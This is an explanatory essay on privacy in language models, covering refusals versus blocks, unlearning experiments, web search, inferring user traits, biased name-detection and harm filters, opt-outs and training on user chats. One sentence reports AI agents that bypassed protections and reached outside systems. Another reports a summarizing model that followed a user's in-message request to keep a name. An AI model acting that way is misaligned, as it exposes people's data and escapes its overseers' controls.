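| Trained to refuse | Completes the task | Also refuses | May answer or refuse |
| Output blocked | Stops | Responds normally | Stops when it reaches the name |

The harmless task could be putting a list of names in alphabetical order. If the assistant stops partway through, the likely cause is a block, and repeating the task through the developer interface can confirm it. This check worked in 2024 because OpenAI filtered only ChatGPT, but it wouldn't work if a company applied the same filter to its developer interface too.

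Giving the assistant the answer distinguishes a lack of knowledge from a block, but not always from a refusal. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI wanted its assistant to translate, summarize or analyze text that a user had provided, even if it would otherwise withhold the contents, because the user already had them. An assistant that would refuse to reveal Lind's number may therefore repeat it from a letter the user provides.

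Ignorance and uncertainty are the hardest to separate. A model that is unsure and one that is only guessing may both give different answers when someone repeats the question in new conversations. Researchers who can inspect a model's probabilities can compare the probability of the true answer with those of many false ones, as Staufer did with WikiMem. If the true answer ranks highest, the model probably learned something. If it doesn't, the model may still hold the fact in a form that the test didn't detect. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models often store more knowledge than they express.

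### One question about three people

Suppose that someone asks an assistant without web access for the phone numbers of Marta Lind, the mayor of Toronto and the user.

If a user asks for Lind's phone number, the assistant will probably say that it can't share personal contact details. If it gives the same reply for an invented name, it is following a rule and may not have her number. Models tend to memorize few phone numbers, so a refusal can wrongly suggest that the assistant is withholding one. Asking for the pharmacy's number, which the rules allow it to share, lets the assistant say that it doesn't know.

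Refusing to give the mayor's office number would be an error, since the number is public. Answering "I don't know" would be acceptable. It could mean that a filter had masked the number by mistake, or that the model never learned the ten digits from the few pages that contained them. The worst answer would be an invented number, which might look just like a real one.

Excluding personal data from training makes almost no difference when users ask for their own number, because a model's parameters don't identify who is typing. Even if the number was in the training data, the assistant couldn't connect it with the user unless the conversation, a saved memory or a linked account supplied a name. If the user gave the number earlier, the assistant should repeat it on request, because refusing would protect nobody.

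### Removing a person from a trained model

Refusals and blocks leave a person's data in the model. Unlearning changes the model itself, ideally until it behaves as if the data had never been in its training set. The most reliable way to do this is to retrain the model without the data. Boglioni and colleagues call this the most straightforward solution but consider it infeasible because training is so expensive. Retraining can also expose other people's details, as Borkar and colleagues found with email addresses.

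Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead. They use a forget set, which contains questions and answers the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains those it should keep. One simple method, Gradient Difference, trains the model to make its predictions worse on the forget set and keep them good on the retain set. In its plainest form, it lowers this quantity:

L(retain set) − L(forget set)

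L is the model's loss, which is low when the model gives the true answers a high probability. Other methods look for the parameters that seem to hold the unwanted facts and change only those.

It is hard to check whether such a method has removed a fact or only hidden it, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores what it learned. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance where the facts would go. They continued pretraining two open models, with about 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture that included text about 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. For each group, they randomly chose 5% of the parameters from a pool containing most of the model's parameters. Text about a group could change only the parameters chosen for that group, while ordinary text could change them all.

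The researchers then picked people whose details the models had learned and tried to remove an email address, a birth city, a phone number or a driver's license number. They tested three existing methods, along with a version of Gradient Difference that was given the exact parameters to change. For each method, they measured how well the size and direction of its changes distinguished the parameters that held the forget set from the rest. As with AUROC for confidence, a score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

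### What approximate unlearning leaves behind

SimNPO, the best existing method, seemed to work well when judged only by the model's output, but it was hardly better than chance at changing the right parameters. On email addresses in the smaller model, it lowered recall of the forgotten details almost as far as the method that was given their location, though it also did some harm to the model's general abilities. It scored only 0.515 for changing the right parameters, compared with 0.915 for the method given the location. The other two existing methods, MemFlex and AlphaEdit, reduced recall less and were no more precise.

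Some of the removed details also came back. The researchers trained the altered models a little further on details of other invented people, then asked up to 200 times about each of the 100 people in the forget set. Many of the email addresses removed with MemFlex and AlphaEdit reappeared, as did some removed with SimNPO. The informed method leaked the fewest addresses.

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that changing the right parameters makes unlearning more robust. Their email results support this, but their results for phone and license numbers are less clear. SimNPO, despite its poor precision, resisted the attack on these numbers as well as the informed method did, and in one setting MemFlex leaked no phone numbers. Imprecise methods can evidently resist the attack for some kinds of data, and the researchers leave the reason for future work.

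The test was easier than a real erasure request in that the forget and retain sets always contained different types of detail, such as email addresses to forget and birth cities to retain. The researchers chose this design because some methods did badly in early trials where both sets contained the same type. AlphaEdit couldn't selectively remove facts that resembled those it was meant to keep, and stronger settings damaged both almost equally. A developer who removes Lind's email address from a commercial model has to keep the email addresses of companies, helplines and public offices.

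The test was also unusual in ways that could matter in either direction. Text and questions about invented people made up about 44% of the added training data, far more than any real person's share of a training set. An ordinary model may also spread a fact over many parameters, leaving no small set to change. Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining sensitive data to chosen parameters during training, which would make later removal easier. But the developer would first have to recognize the sensitive text, and could miss a sentence about an unnamed pharmacist's stroke, just as a filter does.

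Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further and could bring back some of the removed details. People who can only chat with an assistant can't do this, so an imperfect method may protect Lind reasonably well from them. The EDPB's test for anonymity covers every means someone is reasonably likely to use, so it could give different results for the same method in an open and a closed model.

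Regulators have no ready solution either. Stan reports that the ICO expects industry, regulators and ministers will need to work together to resolve the conflict between training practices and UK data protection law. According to Jameson, the expectations for developers that the ICO published in October 2026 include people's rights over their data.

### What an altered model answers instead

Someone whose data a developer has removed will want to know what the model now says about them. The usual definition of successful unlearning doesn't settle this. Boglioni and colleagues describe the goal as output that differs substantially from the unwanted answer. If the model used to give Lind's real email address, "I don't know", a refusal and a false address would all count as success.

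Their measurements have the same limitation. They record how much of the true answer the model produces, how much of that answer it must be given before it completes the rest, and the probability it assigns to that answer. Low scores on all three don't show whether the model abstains, refuses or invents an answer.

An early experiment shows that a model trained to forget someone can invent facts about them. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft made a model forget the Harry Potter novels by training it toward generic alternatives to the books' names and phrases. When asked who Harry Potter was, the altered model described him as a British actor, writer and director. The same kind of answer about a real person would break the GDPR's accuracy rule. A later benchmark, RWKU (2024), tests whether models can forget real people, but it uses famous ones, while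 most people who want their data removed have little public record. Boglioni and colleagues note that tests on facts already in a model are realistic but give researchers little control over, for instance, how often those facts appeared in the training data.

A model that has perfectly unlearned a person's data may still make up answers about that person. It would behave as if it had never trained on the data, and models sometimes make up answers about people missing from their training data. A developer would also need to train the model to say "I don't know" and test for that separately.

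### When an assistant can search the web

Web search can undo most of what exclusion or unlearning achieves, because the model only has to find the answer in the pages it receives. Exclusion could also lead assistants to look people up more often. Models that Cohen and colleagues trained on text without names searched more often than ordinary models, though nobody has shown this effect in a commercial assistant.

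Search also makes some forms of masking less useful. If a model learned from Lind's masked biography that the island's pharmacist studied in Uppsala, an assistant could look up who runs the pharmacy and connect that detail to a name. It could also combine details from pages that each reveal little, such as a choir program, a race result and a photo caption.

Once an assistant can search the web, people's privacy depends mostly on what it will look up and repeat. OpenAI's rule against giving out private information therefore applies even when the information is online. Blocks on specific names also still apply when an assistant can search. In 2024, Ars Technica expected ChatGPT to have trouble answering questions about the site's own article on the blocked names, because the article contained them.

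Search often makes answers about people more accurate. An assistant can cite a page, as the 2025 rules recommended for personal data, and the user can check it. If the page is wrong or out of date, its owner can correct it, and the next answer may improve without retraining. But search results for a common name mix pages about several people, and an assistant may combine a theater professor's career with the record of someone who used his name.

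Correct answers found through search can also hide what the model would produce without it. Once ChatGPT could look up Arve Hjalmar Holmen, it stopped repeating the story that he had murdered his sons. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that noyb was still concerned that the false information might remain in the training data. The model seems to have made the story up, so it was probably never there. A better reason for concern is that the same parameters could produce the story again whenever the assistant answers without searching.

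Stan reports that the ICO has opened a call for evidence and asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests and uses of AI agents, in which some agents bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Filtering training data cannot solve the privacy problem that arises when an agent gathers personal data while it works.

### Guessing who the user is

A model can also produce personal data that was never on the web by inferring it from what users write. If someone mentions that the ferry was late again and the pharmacy had to open without them, a model can infer that they probably work at a pharmacy and live on or near an island. Spelling and vocabulary may suggest their country, and a reference to a school reunion may suggest their age.

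In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models real Reddit comments and asked them to guess the writers' traits, such as location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. The researchers judged the guesses against labels assigned by human readers, so the figures partly measure agreement with careful human guesses, but a model can make such guesses far faster and more cheaply than a person can. Running the comments through a tool that removes personal details did little to stop the models from guessing correctly.

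Removing personal data from the training set wouldn't prevent a model from inferring details about a user from what they write. The model doesn't need any record of the user, only general knowledge about places, jobs and ways of writing, which developers want it to have. A filter strict enough to remove such knowledge, like the link between ferries and islands, would ruin the model for ordinary use.

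The remaining task is to control how assistants use such guesses. A guess about someone's income or health can affect the advice they get even if the assistant never mentions it, so refusing to state guesses isn't enough. Mowshowitz interprets the new Model Spec to mean that models should adjust to what they have learned about a user, silently or naturally when possible, without generalizing too far or giving away private information. Adjusting silently makes conversations smoother, but users can't correct a wrong guess they never see.

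## Who drops out of the data

Some people's data is more likely to be left out of training sets than other people's. Software finds some names more reliably than others, some websites block AI crawlers, European law gives people a right to object that many people elsewhere lack, and some users keep their chats out of training. When a filter misses someone's name, their data stays in the training set and they lose privacy, but when it masks too much text about a group of people, the model learns less about that group.

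Tests of name detectors measure how privacy filters change text, but not what a model learns from the filtered text. Research on harmful content and website opt-outs covers data excluded for purposes other than privacy.

### Names that software misses

Mishra, He and Belli found in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2020) that name-recognition systems worked better on first names common among White Americans than on those common among other groups. They attributed part of the gap to training data that contained more White names.

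Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022), in *Behind the Mask*, then tested three tools that mask personal details: Amazon's and Google's commercial tools, and Microsoft's free one, Presidio. They inserted thousands of names into 32 sentences from customer-service chats. They assigned a first name to a group if more than 75% of people with that name identified with it. The table shows how often each tool missed a name.

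| Names | Amazon | Google | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First names of similar frequency: Asian and Pacific Islander | 38.2% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
| First names of similar frequency: White | 25.3% | 18.6% | 25.8% |
| New York children's first names: Black | 28.9% | 56.3% | 32.6% |
| New York children's first names: White | 26.9% | 29.2% | 25.9% |
| Full names in the US Congress: Asian and Pacific Islander | 23.0% | 12.1% | 11.7% |
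| Full names in the US Congress: White or other | 12.1% | 6.7% | 7.7% |

None of the differences between these pairs was statistically significant for Presidio. The pattern also varied between datasets. In another set of first names with similar frequencies, Google's tool missed White names slightly more often than Black ones, and Amazon's tool did worst on Hispanic names.

Short names and names with another meaning caused many of the errors. The tools missed 42% of first names that are also ordinary words or places, compared with 24% of other first names. They had particular trouble with very short Asian names such as "My" and "Do". A double meaning didn't affect all groups equally. For example, the tools missed "Egypt", a mostly Black name in the data, more often than "Georgia", a mostly White one.

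Newer language models recognize common names almost perfectly but can still fail on rare ones. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), Pham, Kairouz and colleagues collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. One was Albanir, a rare Brazilian name that resembles Albania. They put each name into five short texts that could describe either a person or a thing.

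GPT-5 detected 97% of popular American names but 72% of the unusual ones, and only 12% of those that resembled minerals. The smaller GPT-5 mini detected 86% of the unusual names. The test texts were deliberately ambiguous, so the models would probably do better on ordinary web pages. Human volunteers recognized only about two-thirds of a selection of names that the models often got wrong. The mineral result doesn't measure a demographic difference, but the researchers warn that people whose names fall outside a model's dominant languages may get less protection.

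In the newest test, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026, *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*) ran several tools on 1,067 real narratives from American police reports. OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of them, Presidio in 71.3%, and a tool running on GPT-5.4 in 22.8%. The researchers' own program, which gives GPT-4.1 instructions written for police reports, missed at least one name in 2.1%. But they had used the same reports to improve it, so it might do worse on new ones.

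A tool that catches nearly every name can still miss at least one in most documents. If it catches 96.5% of names, a narrative contains 30 names, and the errors are independent, the chance that it catches all 30 is 0.965³⁰, or about 34%. It would therefore miss at least one name in about 66% of such narratives. Walia and colleagues' figures cover all the narratives together, so they don't show whether the tools missed some groups' names more often.

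Masking names also hides individuals better than it hides groups. Walia and colleagues estimated how well someone could tell from a narrative, among cases from the same county, whether the person arrested was White. The AUROC was 0.82 with the full narrative. It fell to 0.70 without names, race and skin color, and to 0.63 without locations and further physical details. A model trained on masked police reports could therefore still learn to associate a group with crime, even if it learned nothing about the individuals in them.

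### Languages with less protection

Privacy Filter's performance also depends on the language. De Bourcy and colleagues tested it on artificial texts containing all kinds of personal details, not just names.

| Language | Recall | Precision | Details missed per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5% | 90.5% | 35,000 |
| Portuguese | 93.1% | 93.5% | 69,000 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 92.1% | 91.3% | 79,000 |
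| Russian | 89.0% | 90.0% | 110,000 |
| Arabic | 85.6% | 90.2% | 144,000 |
| Hausa | 80.1% | 72.0% | 199,000 |

The English texts came from a different collection with a similar format, so the comparison is approximate. Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger, had the worst scores on both measures. At these rates, the filter would leave more than five times as many personal details in Hausa text as in English text, and mask more harmless words. Masking harmless words probably does more harm in a language with little text online, because fewer other pages can supply the lost information.

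Uppala found a much wider gap on news and encyclopedia text. On a score that combines precision and recall for people's names, the filter got 0.40 in English, 0.27 in Hindi, 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. Many people in such texts are public figures, whom the filter is supposed to leave alone, so a low score doesn't always mean a mistake. But public figures appear in the texts in every language, so they don't explain why English scored ten times as high as Farsi. Tokenization doesn't explain the gap either, since the filter splits Hindi words into more tokens than Farsi words, yet Hindi scored higher. Uppala thinks uneven training data is the most plausible explanation.

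Larger language models are better at detecting personal data. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller tools in every language. On a combined score for precision and recall, Claude got 0.64, Privacy Filter 0.51 and Presidio 0.20.

Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive details, which include religion, health and trade union membership. Privacy Filter found 57%, but much of this came from its broad labels for account and identity numbers. It still had difficulty with religion, which none of its eight categories covers. A sentence that reveals someone's minority faith is therefore likely to stay in the training set even if the filter works well in that language.

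Combining methods may help. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reported 60.5% recall for their hybrid system across 13 countries and regions, compared with 43.7% for a language model alone and 36.2% for conventional name-recognition software. They caution that the comparison isn't like for like, because they built their system for a fixed list of more than 300 types of detail, while the conventional software covers only a few.

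### What filters for harmful content remove

Research on filters for toxic or low-quality text best shows how filtering changes which people a training set mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models to learn how developers remove harmful content. They found eight approaches, including lists of banned words, blocked websites, toxicity classifiers and classifiers that keep pages resembling Wikipedia. Recent reports tended to describe the filters vaguely, and some, including those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention any. Few developers had tried to check or limit the filters' effect on vulnerable groups.

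The researchers then ran seven filters on five samples of web pages, each with about 103,000 English documents. They identified people in the text by matching names to Wikidata, which also supplied their gender and origin. They used "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonized countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

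| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
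| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Each of the five harm filters removed the largest share from a group of women. Subject matter seems to explain part of this. The Shutterstock list mostly matched sexual words. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not one of these women's five most common occupations in the unfiltered text.

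Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically increase the underrepresentation of women. Their data support this, but the effect is far smaller than the imbalance that already existed on the web. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the Shutterstock list was applied, which had the largest effect of the five. The filter based on Reddit links raised women's share to 24.7% because it removed more text about men.

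These removal rates don't predict what a privacy filter would do, because they come from filters that detect sexual words, slurs and abuse, not personal data. Like those filters, though, a privacy filter would remove people along with the subjects and sources it targets. It has to distinguish public figures from private individuals. If it does this by how much text exists about someone, it will probably classify more women than men as private and mask them. Researchers could test this by counting mentions before and after running Privacy Filter, but nobody seems to have done so. They would need another way to identify people without Wikidata entries, whom a privacy filter is mainly meant to protect.

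### What website opt-outs cost

Some of the most useful websites are the most likely to opt out. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of the tokens in C4, but at least 28% of the tokens from its most important, actively maintained sources. Most of these restrictions appeared within a year.

A robots.txt file doesn't give the owner's reason for blocking crawlers. A publisher that wants payment for its articles and a support forum that wants to protect its members may use the same line. Research on opt-outs has mainly concerned copyright, so it shows what a model loses when owners withhold their text for any reason, but not how much of that loss comes from protecting privacy.

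In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Dongyang Fan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Apertus, measured this loss. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. The models scored almost the same on general knowledge, but excluding major publishers lowered performance in specialist fields such as biomedical research.

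This makes sense because thousands of sites repeat common facts, while a few publishers hold much of the detailed medical literature. The result is weak evidence of what a model would lose if people-search sites or personal blogs opted out, since biomedical papers mostly aren't about named private individuals. The result could also change as more sites opt out.

Apertus applies the same kind of rule to much larger models, but it has no otherwise identical model trained with the excluded pages, so its test scores can't show how much knowledge the models lost because of the rule.

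### Meta and Europeans' posts

Meta argues that leaving Europeans' data out makes AI worse for Europeans. In June 2024, the Irish regulator asked the company to delay training on public Facebook and Instagram posts from the EU. Meta replied that without local information it could offer Europeans only a second-rate experience. In its April 2025 announcement, *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans*, the company said its models needed varied data to understand dialects, colloquial language, local knowledge, and how different countries use humor and sarcasm. It started training on adults' public posts the next month, excluding private messages and the posts of people who had objected.

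The privacy group noyb answered that Meta didn't need everyone's posts. It pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had built better models without owning a social network. It also argued that if just 10% of Meta's users consented, the company would have enough text for its models to learn European languages. A 10% consent rate may be optimistic, because a survey of German users that noyb commissioned later in 2025 found that only 7% wanted Meta to train AI on their data.

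The Higher Regional Court of Cologne sided with Meta in May 2025, when a consumer group tried to stop the training. In a preliminary ruling, it found that Meta had no less intrusive alternative that would be equally effective. The court based this finding on the legal arguments before it and did not test what the posts add to a model.

Neither side seems to have published such a test. Meta's claim is plausible for dialects and for languages with little informal writing elsewhere online, but much weaker for standard German or French, which have plenty of other text. The critics' comparison with OpenAI and Mistral is also weak evidence, because those companies' models differ from Meta's in many other ways, and a high overall score can hide poor performance in a dialect. Apertus shows that developers can train a model on more than 1,800 languages without private access to a social network, but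 it doesn't show that the model handles Sicilian sarcasm as well as one trained on Sicilians' posts.

A fair experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one with the posts and one without, and ask native speakers to judge their answers in each language. A third model, trained only on posts from people who consented, would test noyb's claim directly.

### Conversations with assistants

Users' conversations with assistants are another source of informal language, and developers have increasingly made training on them the default. Until August 2025, Anthropic didn't normally train on consumers' chats with Claude. It then asked users to choose, with the switch already set to allow training, and said it would store chats for five years instead of 30 days for those who left it on. Google announced the same month that it would use a sample of the files people upload to Gemini to improve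 its services unless they turned a setting off. OpenAI already trained on consumer chats unless users opted out, but not on business customers' chats.

By April 2026, six major US developers were training on customers' chats by default, according to *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (King and Saade, 2026). At least two major chatbots offered no opt-out. Developers could also train on photos, voice recordings and documents users uploaded, and they published little about whether they removed identifying details first.

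Agents can act in a user's other accounts, so they could have extended this to private mail. *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published by Ireland's Data Protection Commission on 4 December, reports that several global technology companies, which it doesn't name, had planned to train on private messages that their agents or similar tools accessed. They dropped the plans after the regulator told them that such training breaks the GDPR. Several also committed not to train on special categories of data, such as health data, though talks on this continue.

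The regulator also reminded people that they can opt out of AI training. But an opt-out works poorly for anyone who isn't the user. If Marta Lind emails a customer whose AI agent can read the inbox, she probably doesn't know the agent exists, and she has no setting to change. The same problem arises when a customer types her name into an ordinary chat with an AI.

Software that removes names from chats can also fail more often for some names than others. Pham and colleagues tested the instructions behind Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to summarize how people use Claude without identifying them. Unusual names appeared in 3.9% of the summaries. That rose to 18.2% when the user's message also asked Claude to keep the name unchanged, because the summarizing model sometimes followed that request itself. Popular names appeared in 7.6% of summaries with or without the request. Clio doesn't prepare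 training data, but a training-data filter that relies on a language model could make the same mistake.

Nobody seems to have measured how users who allow training differ from those who opt out, or how the difference changes an assistant's behavior. Some difference is likely, since people with sensitive problems have more reason to opt out. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users discuss a serious illness, and half of them opt out, compared with a tenth of the other users. The remaining chats come from 50 people who discuss an illness and 810 who don't. The share of users who discuss an illness falls from 10% to 5.8%, and the assistant is trained on fewer examples of what they need.

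The effect on the assistant could still be small, because developers can pay people to write examples or give more weight to the chats that remain. Including more people can also make others' personal details easier to extract, as Borkar and colleagues found. Developers could check whether people who share their chats differ from those who withhold them by comparing the chats' language, country and length, without reading the withheld ones. To find out whether the difference matters, they could recruit volunteers from both groups, train a separate assistant on each group's chats, and have both groups rate the answers.
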